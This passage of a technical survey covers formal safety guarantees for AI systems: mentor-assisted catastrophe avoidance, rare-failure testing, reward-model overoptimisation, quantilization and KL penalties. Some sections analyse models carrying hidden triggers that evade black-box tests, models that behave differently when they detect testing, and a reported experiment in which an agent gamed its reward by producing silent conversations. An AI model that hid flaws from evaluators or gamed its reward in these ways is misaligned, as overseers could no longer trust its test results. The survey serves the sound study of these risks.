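A finite list of theories and states is unrealistic for most tasks, where the agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many situations. At each step, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise its chance of surviving the whole run, which is the product of the probabilities for the actions it takes. It never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

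The first result is an impossibility theorem. Suppose a run lasts a million steps and the agent may ask 1,000 questions. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. An adversary divides this range into 10,000 sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

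The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong step carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 0.00001. The mentor knows the safe action in every section and always survives. In general, as the run gets longer, an agent's worst-case regret goes to 1 if the share of steps on which it asks questions goes to zero.

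This resembles guessing birthdays from ID numbers, because the answer in one section carries no information about the answer in any other. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated.

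They also assume local generalisation (which the example above satisfies too). If the mentor chose an action in one situation, then using that action in a similar situation, in place of the mentor's own choice there, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between the two situations),

where L is a fixed number. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

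The algorithm uses a standard learning method that gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor, and it queries the mentor at random times to keep those weights accurate. Before taking the action this method proposes, the algorithm looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. The learning method keeps the number of mistakes low, while this check limits the risk from each one. If the algorithm makes 3,000 mistakes, each with a risk of at most one in a million, the total risk is at most 0.3%.

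Both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero as the planned length of the run increases. This is possible, even though the chance of a disaster can't fall as a run goes on, because the designer sets the algorithm's caution according to the planned length. An agent due to run for a million steps is more careful from the start than one due to run for a thousand.

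A useful agent must earn high reward as well as avoid catastrophe, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could do both. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, under similar assumptions. In this setting, the agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, some actions are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. Regret compares the agent's whole run with the run the mentor would have had from the same start. If the mentor would go to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every step.

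The proof splits regret into the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations the agent meets. If R bounds the total excess risk of catastrophe for every risk function that satisfies the assumptions, the first loss is at most T × R over T steps and the second is at most R. So if R is 0.1% over 10,000 steps, the agent earns at most about 10 units less than the mentor, out of a possible 10,000.

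Local generalisation is a substantial assumption. If the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumped at exactly 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would have to count as far apart. Someone therefore has to supply a measure of distance that reflects danger, and dangerous differences can look small, as with a misplaced decimal point in a prescription. The algorithm doesn't need to know L, but it needs exact distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. They also cite a proof that without local generalisation, the task can be impossible even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn.

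### How long the guarantees take

Safety in the limit isn't enough for a developer, who needs to know the risk over a definite number of steps. The 2025 paper does give rates. Up to constants and logarithms, the average regret per step and the share of steps with questions both shrink like

T^(−1/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The rate is slow because the agent has to collect the mentor's answers throughout the space of situations. To have an answer within about a tenth of the range of every point, it needs about 10 questions on a line, 100 in a square and 10 billion in ten dimensions.

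| Dimensions | Steps until the factor falls to 10% | Steps until it falls to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10^4 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 10^22 | 10^44 |
| 100 | 10^202 | 10^404 |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and they expect an initial set of examples could improve the bounds a lot. A good description of the task might also need only a few dimensions. But the current guarantees are of no practical use for an agent whose situations take ten or more dimensions to describe.

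An average regret of 10% could also mean that one run in ten falls into a trap at the start. The separate bound on catastrophe is more useful here, but it shrinks just as slowly.

With one dimension, a million steps and all constants equal to 1, the agent asks roughly 32,000 questions. At a minute each, the mentor needs more than 500 hours to answer them. A developer can decide whether safety here is worth that much of the mentor's time.

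### Actions that no mentor would take

All these guarantees depend on the mentor's safety. Suppose the mentor makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 consultations. Over 32,000 consultations, the chance of disaster is about 27%, even if the agent itself never makes a mistake. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no such mentor exists. This is sensible advice, but avoiding an application means giving up all the capability it would have offered.

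Developers can find experienced pilots and surgeons to serve as mentors, but it is much harder to find a mentor for a task that no human can do. Kosoy concedes in the 2017 post that the conditions on the mentor are unrealistic for humans. They also make the model unsuitable for using AI to prevent catastrophes, Kosoy writes, because the mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. MIRI's summary mentions a later variant in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that the mentor couldn't prevent alone.

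A mentor doesn't need to understand every danger to avoid it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. But mentors who stay safe out of habit also avoid unfamiliar actions that would have been harmless and very useful.

If the untried action is beyond the mentor's skill, the mentor never takes it in either world. The agent then learns nothing about it by watching the mentor, and the inequality at the start of this section applies again. Kosoy's theorem excludes this case because it requires the mentor to take a best action some of the time in every state. So a mentor can remove the trade-off for actions the mentor sometimes takes, but it remains for other actions unless the agent learns about them in some other way.

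An agent can still far outperform its mentor by combining actions that the mentor takes. Suppose a mentor picks the best action 10% of the time at each step of a 20-step task. The mentor completes the best sequence once in 10^20 attempts on average, while an agent that has learned the best action at each step can complete it every time. The agents of Plaut and colleagues are not guaranteed to outperform their mentor in this way. They never observe rewards and learn only what the mentor would do, so they cannot find out which actions would be better.

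Greater skill may also lead the agent into situations the mentor has never faced. A surgeon supervising an AI system may know what to do in every operation a human would attempt, but not halfway through one that only the AI could have started. Kosoy's conditions require the mentor to be safe in those situations too. A developer could instead have the agent abstain in them or stay close to a trusted policy, but the agent then gives up some of what its extra skill could achieve.

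Some mistakes can be made reversible. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents try to ensure that a child may break an arm but not a neck, and they hope that by adulthood the child can judge which risks are too dangerous to explore. Developers can similarly use simulations and restricted test environments to limit the harm from an agent's mistakes. This works only to the extent that these environments resemble the real world, and Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations once deployed.

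An agent might also learn from mistakes that are bad but not fatal. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after a serious case of food poisoning. In the two-world example, the agent gets no such warning about the untried action. If trying it on a small scale caused minor harm in the bad world and none in the good one, the agent could tell the worlds apart and survive without a mentor. Their model doesn't yet cover this kind of learning.

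## Ruling out rare failures by testing

Before releasing a system, a developer can run it many times in a setting where its mistakes hurt nobody. Suppose it fails on a share p of requests. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). When p is above 3/n, that chance is below 5%. So after n tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

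After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.0003, so the system could still fail 300 times in a million uses. It may never fail, but the tests don't show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million clean tests. A stricter goal is to be 95% confident that the chance of no failures in a million uses is at least 95%. This takes about 58 million clean tests.

Real evaluations are usually far smaller. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, it could still misbehave in this way as often as about once in 930 runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur once the public uses a model.

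The rule also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Running 10,000 slight variations on 100 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests.

### When use differs from testing

The limit of 3/n holds only if requests in use come from the same source as the tests. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, bound how much worse a rule can do when the source changes. For every rule in a hypothesis class,

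error in use ≤ error in testing + D + λ.

Two rules in the class may disagree at different rates in testing and in use. D is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of rules. λ is the lowest sum of error in testing and error in use that any single rule in the class achieves.

With test data alone, a developer can estimate only the error in testing. To estimate D, the developer also needs requests from use, but not the right answers to them. Estimating λ does require those answers, and with enough of them the developer could measure the error in use directly. In practice, people usually assume that λ is small, meaning that some rule works well in both settings.

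If the error in testing is 1%, D is 5% and λ is 2%, the error in use is at most 8%. But the bound can easily become too high to be useful. Suppose snow makes up 0.1% of a self-driving car's tests but all of one owner's driving. If the class contains two rules that always disagree in snow and never disagree elsewhere, D is 99.9%, so the bound is at least 99.9%. The car may still drive well in snow, because the bound is only an upper limit.

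For rare failures, the ratio between how common each kind of request is in use and in testing is more useful than the difference. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate is at most ten times as high in use. After 10,000 clean tests, that limits failures to 3,000 in a million uses. However, the tests can't establish that the factor of ten is correct.

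### Failures that depend on a hidden condition

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs. The model behaves exactly like a safe model unless a hidden trigger is present. The trigger appears in at most a share ε of test requests but in at least a share δ of requests after deployment, and it changes the average loss by L.

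A passive tester draws m requests at random from the test source and then estimates the average loss in use. By the two-point method, whatever estimate the tester uses, its average error for either the safe model or the unsafe one is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the chance that no test contains the trigger. When mε is at most 1/6, the whole expression is at least 5δL/24.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test request in 100,000 but in one request in 100 in use, and that a model with the flaw always responds to it by causing a harm with a loss of 1. The harm rate in use is then 1% if the model has the flaw and zero if it doesn't. After 10,000 tests, any estimate of this rate is off by at least 0.23 percentage points on average in one of the two cases. With 300,000 tests, there is a 95% chance that the trigger appears at least once, and the minimum average error falls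 to about 0.01 points.

An adaptive tester can choose any request and use earlier answers to decide what to try next. To defeat this tester, Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible requests in a pattern that looks random. Each new request then has probability ε of being a trigger, whatever the tester has learned so far. The lower bound becomes

(εL/4) × (1 − mε),

which is at least 7εL/32 when mε is at most 1/8. This is much weaker, because triggers scattered in this way are on average as rare in use as in testing, so δ drops out. In the example, the bound is about a thousandth of the passive one. It adds little to the rule of three, which already implies that 10,000 clean tests can't rule out a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests.

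Srivastava also shows that a model can pass every feasible test and still fail on every request it receives in deployment, if whoever writes those requests has a secret key that the tester lacks. This result relies on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography.

Srivastava's way out is to look inside the model. Suppose a probe reads the model's internal state and reports whether the trigger is present. Its quality γ is the share of triggers it detects plus the share of ordinary requests it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate the average loss in use to within r, with a probability of error of at most η, Srivastava calculates that it is enough to have

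(18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from use and as many from testing. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1.5 million of each.

This is a weaker case for looking inside the model than it seems. The tester with the probe gets requests sampled from actual use, which the other testers do not. With about 18,000 of those requests, any tester could get the same accuracy without a probe by running the model on them and counting the failures. The proof also contains a mistake in its correction for the probe's errors, which is supposed to recover the true loss on triggers. If 10% of requests are triggers, every trigger causes harm and nothing else does, the corrected estimate for this probe is 56% when it should be 100%. Probes may still be useful, for example if they reveal a trigger that nobody suspected,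 but the theorem doesn't establish how useful they are.

It is also unclear how natural such models are. Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. A tester who thinks of snow can order more tests in snow, and the passive bound then falls quickly. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce triggers scattered at random over all requests, although someone could plant one deliberately, as Souly and colleagues did.

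The more worrying natural case is a model that recognises tests. Its trigger is that nobody seems to be testing it, so ε is close to zero and δ is close to one. If ε is exactly zero, the lower bound stays the same however many tests of the same kind the developer runs. Tests that the model can't distinguish from real use would help.

### Certifying a whole family of tasks

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, examines when a finite number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. This depends heavily on whether the claim is about averages or about every case.

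Suppose a developer wants to know a model's error rate for each of 1,000 groups of users. If the groups ask about completely different things, a test for one group reveals nothing about the others. If their requests overlap, the developer can draw tests from a common mixture and reuse each result for many groups, giving it more weight where that request is more common. For k groups, a margin of r and a probability of error of η, the number of tests needed is at most a constant times

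(1 + V) × ln(k/η) / r².

V, which Wu and colleagues call the χ²-radius, measures how far the groups lie from the best common mixture. If each group draws evenly on a different half of the same list of topics, V is at most 1. Ignoring its constant, the formula then gives about seven times as many tests for 1,000 groups as for one, at 95% confidence. If the 1,000 groups have nothing in common, V is 999 and the formula gives about 3,300 times as many. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a broad range of testing methods, the number of tests must grow with V, provided that no group concentrates too heavily on requests that the tests almost never include.

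A claim that a model never fails is much harder to certify. Suppose an input is a string of 40 zeros and ones, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and a tester can try a million of them, choosing each one in the light of earlier results. One model never fails. Another fails on a block of 274,877 consecutive inputs in a random place. The tests miss the block with a probability of at least 3/4, and the two models then look identical. In general, no method can reliably estimate the number of failing inputs to within M if

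(number of tests) × (2M + 1) ≤ (number of possible inputs) / 4.

Only one in four million inputs fails in the example, so the rule of three would also allow a failure rate this low. But the theorem covers every way of choosing the tests, and it applies to very simple models. A program only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers to fail on exactly one block. The tester may even make more queries than it would take to write out the whole program.

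The theorem no longer applies if the tester knows enough about how failures are distributed. Suppose any faulty model fails exactly when some fixed set of input positions contains an odd number of ones. Every faulty model then fails on exactly half of all inputs, and 20 random tests would miss the fault less than one time in a million. Twenty tests can therefore certify a trillion cases, but only because the tester knew beforehand that any fault would be widespread. Somebody would have to justify such an assumption for a real model, perhaps by studying its internals or how it was trained.

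### An argument from hard calculations

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* that it may be impossible to predict how many mistakes a language model will make when it answers a forbidden request. They treat writing a response as online learning, with each safe response as one rule in a class. The best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of that class. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) proved, under a standard assumption about hard problems, that no fast algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension of every class to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that alignment can be unpredictable, but they think this may help safety, since attackers can't predict which attacks will work either.

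The argument has a serious gap because the hardness result concerns the worst classes, and Spelda and Stritecky don't show that the safe responses of any real model form such a class. The Littlestone dimension also counts the mistakes an adversary could force, which may be far more than the model makes in practice. A tester can estimate a failure rate by running the model, without calculating any dimension, and an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works.

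The paper's demonstration uses only a handful of prompts, and in one of them a false hint was enough to produce an answer that the paper counts as unaligned. The paper also treats the length of a 13-token answer as the mistake bound. But a class needs at least 8,192 rules to have a Littlestone dimension of 13, so the length of one answer can't establish that dimension.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

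The rule of three uses only whether the system failed each test. A language model provides more information, because it assigns a probability to every possible output. A model that refuses a request in testing may have had a one in ten or a one in a million chance of complying.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not appeared in testing. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model responds in a certain harmful way. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare queries scoring that high are. They then extend the line to forecast p for the worst query in a much larger set.

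For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10^−4. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 would then succeed one time in 100, the worst in 100,000 one time in ten, and the worst in a million about one time in three (10^−0.5).

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. When they forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving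 answers to multiple-choice questions, the average error was about five percentage points.

The forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same source as the test queries, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only for query sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the test set. The same extrapolation may work for billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

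Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt after training has made the failure rare. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after that training, then reverse the change and continue past the starting point until failures are common enough to count. They measure how fast the failure rate changes along this path and extrapolate back to the trained model. If a model five steps away from the trained one fails 10% of the time, and the rate falls by a factor of six with each step back, the trained model fails about once in 78,000 runs.

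They tried this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with programming tasks in which it sometimes wrote insecure code. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counting, which were as low as a few in 100,000. Each estimate needed about 1,000 graded runs, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. The worst underestimate was too low by a factor of about eight. An alternative method, which reweights the amplified model's failures, sometimes gave estimates that were too low by a factor of more than 70, because the amplified model rarely failed in the same way as the trained one.

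Other researchers look for more efficient ways to sample. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of its sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the model used for sampling to make the failure more likely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

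These methods can do much better than the rule of three because they assume more. Jones and colleagues assume that the worst queries follow a smooth trend, and Reichherzer and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a nearly straight line. The tester also has to know which failure to look for. The forecasts would fail for a model with Srivastava's hidden trigger, because without the trigger its probabilities are exactly those of a safe model.

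### Does capability make testing harder?

The rule of three doesn't depend on a model's size or skill. Ten thousand tests without a failure give the same upper limit on the failure rate for a spam filter as for GPT-6 Astra, if the tests are equally representative and the failures equally easy to recognise.

A richer class of models does make it harder to prove that no model in the class is perfect. Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples and a class that can fit any 10 billion examples exactly. The developer tests whether every model in the class makes errors, using a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, whatever the source of the data. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) prove in *Are all models wrong?* that even when every model does make errors, the test will detect this at most 5.5% of the time. Without further assumptions, then, data can't show that a very flexible kind of model must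 make errors.

In the theorems about testing, the difficulty comes mainly from breadth of use. In Wu and colleagues' example, the program that defeats a million tests is tiny but has a trillion possible inputs. A broader range of users tends to raise V, and more uses require the developer to rule out rarer failures. An excellent system that reads one type of X-ray may therefore be easier to test than a mediocre general assistant.

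Capability can still make testing harder in ways these formulas leave out. A model needs some skill to recognise a test, and its failures may be harder to spot when its work is too difficult for the grader to check. Longer tasks also take longer to test. Three million tests need 35 days of running time if each takes a second, and more than 340 years if each takes an hour. But capable models can also help with testing, as when Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write their queries.

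A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by restricting a capable model to a few well-tested tasks. The model can stay as good at those tasks, but people can't use it for anything else.

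## Optimising a learned objective

Testing and much of training need a grader that can recognise failures. For tasks that no program can check, such as giving helpful advice, developers usually train the grader too. People compare a model's responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these people's preferences. They then train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want.

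Every reward model makes some mistakes. These may rarely affect the scores of ordinary responses, but an optimiser selects for high scores, and some of the highest scores are mistakes.

### Small errors and large losses

Suppose a model answers a prompt with an ordinary response 99.99% of the time and a strange one 0.01% of the time. The ordinary response is worth 0.5 and the strange one is worth 0. The reward model scores the ordinary response correctly but gives the strange one a score of 1. On responses drawn from the original model, the reward model's average squared error is only 0.0001, and a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no strange responses. But an optimiser that picks the response with the highest score gives the strange one every time, and its regret is 0.5.

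Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, relate error to regret through coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses an optimiser might choose. The base policy is the model before optimisation. For any other policy, take each response it gives, calculate how many times as likely that response is as under the base policy, and average these ratios over the policy's own responses. Call the result C. If ε is the square root of the reward model's average squared error on the base policy's responses, then its average error on the new policy's responses is at most

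√C × ε.

In the example, ε is 0.01. A policy that always gives the strange response makes it 10,000 times as likely, so C is 10,000 and the limit is 1, which equals the reward model's error on that response.

Better coverage would fix this. If strange responses made up 10% of the data, an average squared error of 0.0001 would allow an error of at most 0.032 on them, too little to mislead the optimiser. If every possible response makes up at least a share c of the data, the reward model is off by at most ε/√c on any of them, where ε² is the average squared error, and picking the highest score leads to a regret of at most twice that. A low enough training error therefore guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the rarest response. With c at 0.0001, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.05 requires an average squared error of about 0.00000006. A language model can write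 so many different responses that c is practically zero.

A cleverer algorithm can't make up for the missing data. It would see the same scores if the strange response really were worth 1, so by the two-point method, it loses at least 0.25 on average in one of the two cases. Huang and colleagues prove a general version. For any algorithm, and any C between 16 and the largest value the base policy allows, there is a case in which some policy with a ratio of at most C beats the algorithm by at least

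¼ × √C × ε.

With C at 10,000 and ε at 0.01, this is 0.25 again.

### Sampling from the best few per cent

A developer who can't correct the proxy can optimise it less strongly. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this, quantilization, in a paper that MIRI summarised. A quantilizer starts with a trusted base policy, ranks the possible actions by proxy score, and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the actions' probabilities under the base policy.

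The guarantee takes one line to prove. If the base policy takes action a with probability γ(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability γ(a)/q if it is in the top fraction and never otherwise. Let h(a) be the expected harm from the action, which can't be negative. Then

quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (1/q) × sum of γ(a)h(a) = (1/q) × base policy's expected harm.

If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million uses and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 uses. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know which actions are dangerous. It is reached only if every dangerous action is in the top 1%.

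Changing q moves the system along a frontier between capability and risk. For example, if the base policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the system's average score is 100 − 50q.

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible disaster rate, per million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plain imitation) | 50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1,000 |

Most of the gain here comes early. Going from 0.01 to 0.001 adds less than half a point but raises the possible harm tenfold. That last step might be worth taking if only one in a thousand actions were really valuable.

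*When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no method gives a better trade-off than quantilization between its score and the limit it can guarantee on harm. Without further information, any single action could be the source of all the base policy's harm, so a strategy that takes some action more than 100 times as often as the base policy could cause more than 100 times as much harm. To guarantee at most 100 times the harm, a strategy must keep every action within that ratio. It then gets the highest score by taking the best actions 100 times as often as the base policy does, until the probabilities add up to one, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The proof covers only what can be guaranteed without further information, so a developer who knows something about where the danger lies may do better.

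The optimality result also assumes that the proxy leaves out only harms. Suppose the lower-scoring half of a person's actions each have a hidden benefit of a million units, and the higher-scoring half each have a hidden harm of a million. The person does no harm on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from the harmful half. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If hidden harm can never exceed a small known amount, a developer may as well pick the action with the highest score.

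The trusted base policy usually has to come from people. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. By the rule of three, showing that these people cause disaster at most one time in a million takes 3 million harmless demonstrations. If the demonstrations come from a model that imitates people, the guarantee applies to the model's harm rate, which may be higher than the people's.

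Quantilizers also do badly in repeated decisions. If an agent makes ten choices with q = 0.1 each time, a harmful combination of choices can become 10 billion times as likely as under the base policy. One remedy is to rank whole plans instead of single steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this for problems with a finite number of states, where the unknown harm is a penalty added up over time. It shows that finding the right policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

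Learning theorists already limit search for a similar reason, using structural risk minimisation. The learner considers increasingly large sets of policies but adds the gap from the generalisation bound to each policy's measured error. With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the gap is 0.064 for a set of 100 policies and 0.094 for a set of a million, so searching the larger set is worthwhile only if it lowers the measured error by more than about 0.03. This gap grows much more slowly than the possible harm in quantilization, which is multiplied by 10,000 in going from the best 1 in 100 to the best 1 in a million. But structural risk minimisation needs errors of limited size and test cases with correct answers, drawn from the situations the system will meet, whereas a quantilizer needs no measurements of harm beyond the base policy's average.

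### Penalties for departing from a base policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. They train the model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution, which multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example with the strange response, β = 0.1 raises its probability from 0.01% to 1.5%. Halving β raises it to 69%, so small changes in the penalty can matter a great deal.

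A KL limit does guarantee something. If a response is impossible under the base policy, it stays impossible under any policy with a finite divergence. For responses that are merely unlikely, the guarantee is weak. If the base policy causes harm with probability h and the new policy causes it with probability p, their divergence is at least

p ln(p/h) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − h)).

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. It can raise a risk of one in a million to at most one in 10,000. Another policy with the same divergence can raise the same risk to 38%. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each response becomes, so one response can become vastly more likely while the divergence stays small.

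*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the base policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and all the extreme rewards are errors. A new policy could get rewards above 1,000 once in 100 responses instead of once in a billion. That adds at least 10 to the average reward, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. It could instead get rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses, which also adds at least 10, at a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence, while nearly all its responses stay as good or bad as they were.

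With light tails this doesn't work. If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t), both changes would cost about 10 nats.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. A learner that improves by sampling its own responses would almost never see a reward that occurs once in 10^18 tries. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a divergence of 13.35 nats. They didn't search every sequence, though, and later reward models may behave differently. Capping the reward removes the tail but can create a new error if extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an agent that trades stocks.

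If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimising the learned objective can still give good results. Kwa and colleagues' proof of this is circular at the last step, but the result follows directly from the formula for the best policy if the tails are thin enough. Since exp((quality + error)/β) is the product of exp(quality/β) and exp(error/β), the penalised policy favours high quality and large errors separately. If both are normally distributed with a variance of 1, each average rises by 1/β. At β = 0.5 the measured gain is 4 and the true gain is 2, so the developer gets a real improvement but overestimates its size.

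When errors depend on quality, even light tails can mislead. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad responses, but on those within one unit of the average it makes normal errors with a variance of 4. About one response in 800 then scores above 6 because it is mediocre and has a large error, while one in a billion does so on merit. If a developer accepts only responses above a higher and higher score, their average quality never gets above 1, although the scores keep rising. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but among the mediocre responses, those with a quality near 1 need the smallest errors to pass, so they come to dominate.)

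### When the base policy is an imitation

A further problem arises when the base policy is itself learned. For a language model, it is usually a model that predicts what people would write. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model imitating that person gives it a 1% chance because its prediction is uncertain. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator also takes the action 1% of the time, so it has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

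*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for an ideal imitator that considers every computable theory of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One theory might be that people always behave normally. Another is that they behave normally until some event that has never happened, such as the first snowfall in a city, and then do whatever maximises the reward. Until the event happens, no data can separate the two. If the second theory takes 20 more bits to write down, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the first theory's weight.

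An agent can wait for the event and then adopt the second theory's behaviour, with a divergence of about 20 bits (14 nats) over the rest of its life. Cohen and colleagues prove that this divergence depends on the length of the programs that describe the event and the reward, plus a term for the agent's target reward level and a constant. It doesn't depend on how long the agent lives. More training data helps only because it makes the simplest event that has never happened harder to describe, and this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues faces a similar obstacle, because it can't rule out a catastrophe that follows an untried action.

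No real system is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received reward according to how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the agent's base policy. The experiment limited the agent's total divergence from that policy to either 10 or 20 nats over the 256-token conversation.

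With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and once the transcript contained a pattern of silence, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. A 10-nat budget is enough for an agent to always produce a kind of conversation that the base policy produces once in 22,000 tries, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

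This was one artificial task with a crude reward, and the result was bad teaching, not a catastrophe. But it shows that even a small divergence per token can change behaviour completely. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty responses was about the same or higher. Developers who want to limit unusual behaviour should therefore look at the total divergence.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible theories about the trusted person, using the same rule as the guardrail, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three theories give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and zero, the imitator uses zero, and no agent with a finite budget can take the action. As long as the true theory is in the set, an agent is at least as close to the person as it is to this imitator. The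 imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. An agent held close to human behaviour also gives up some of what superhuman skill could achieve. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and describe their aim as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

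### Taking the best of many samples

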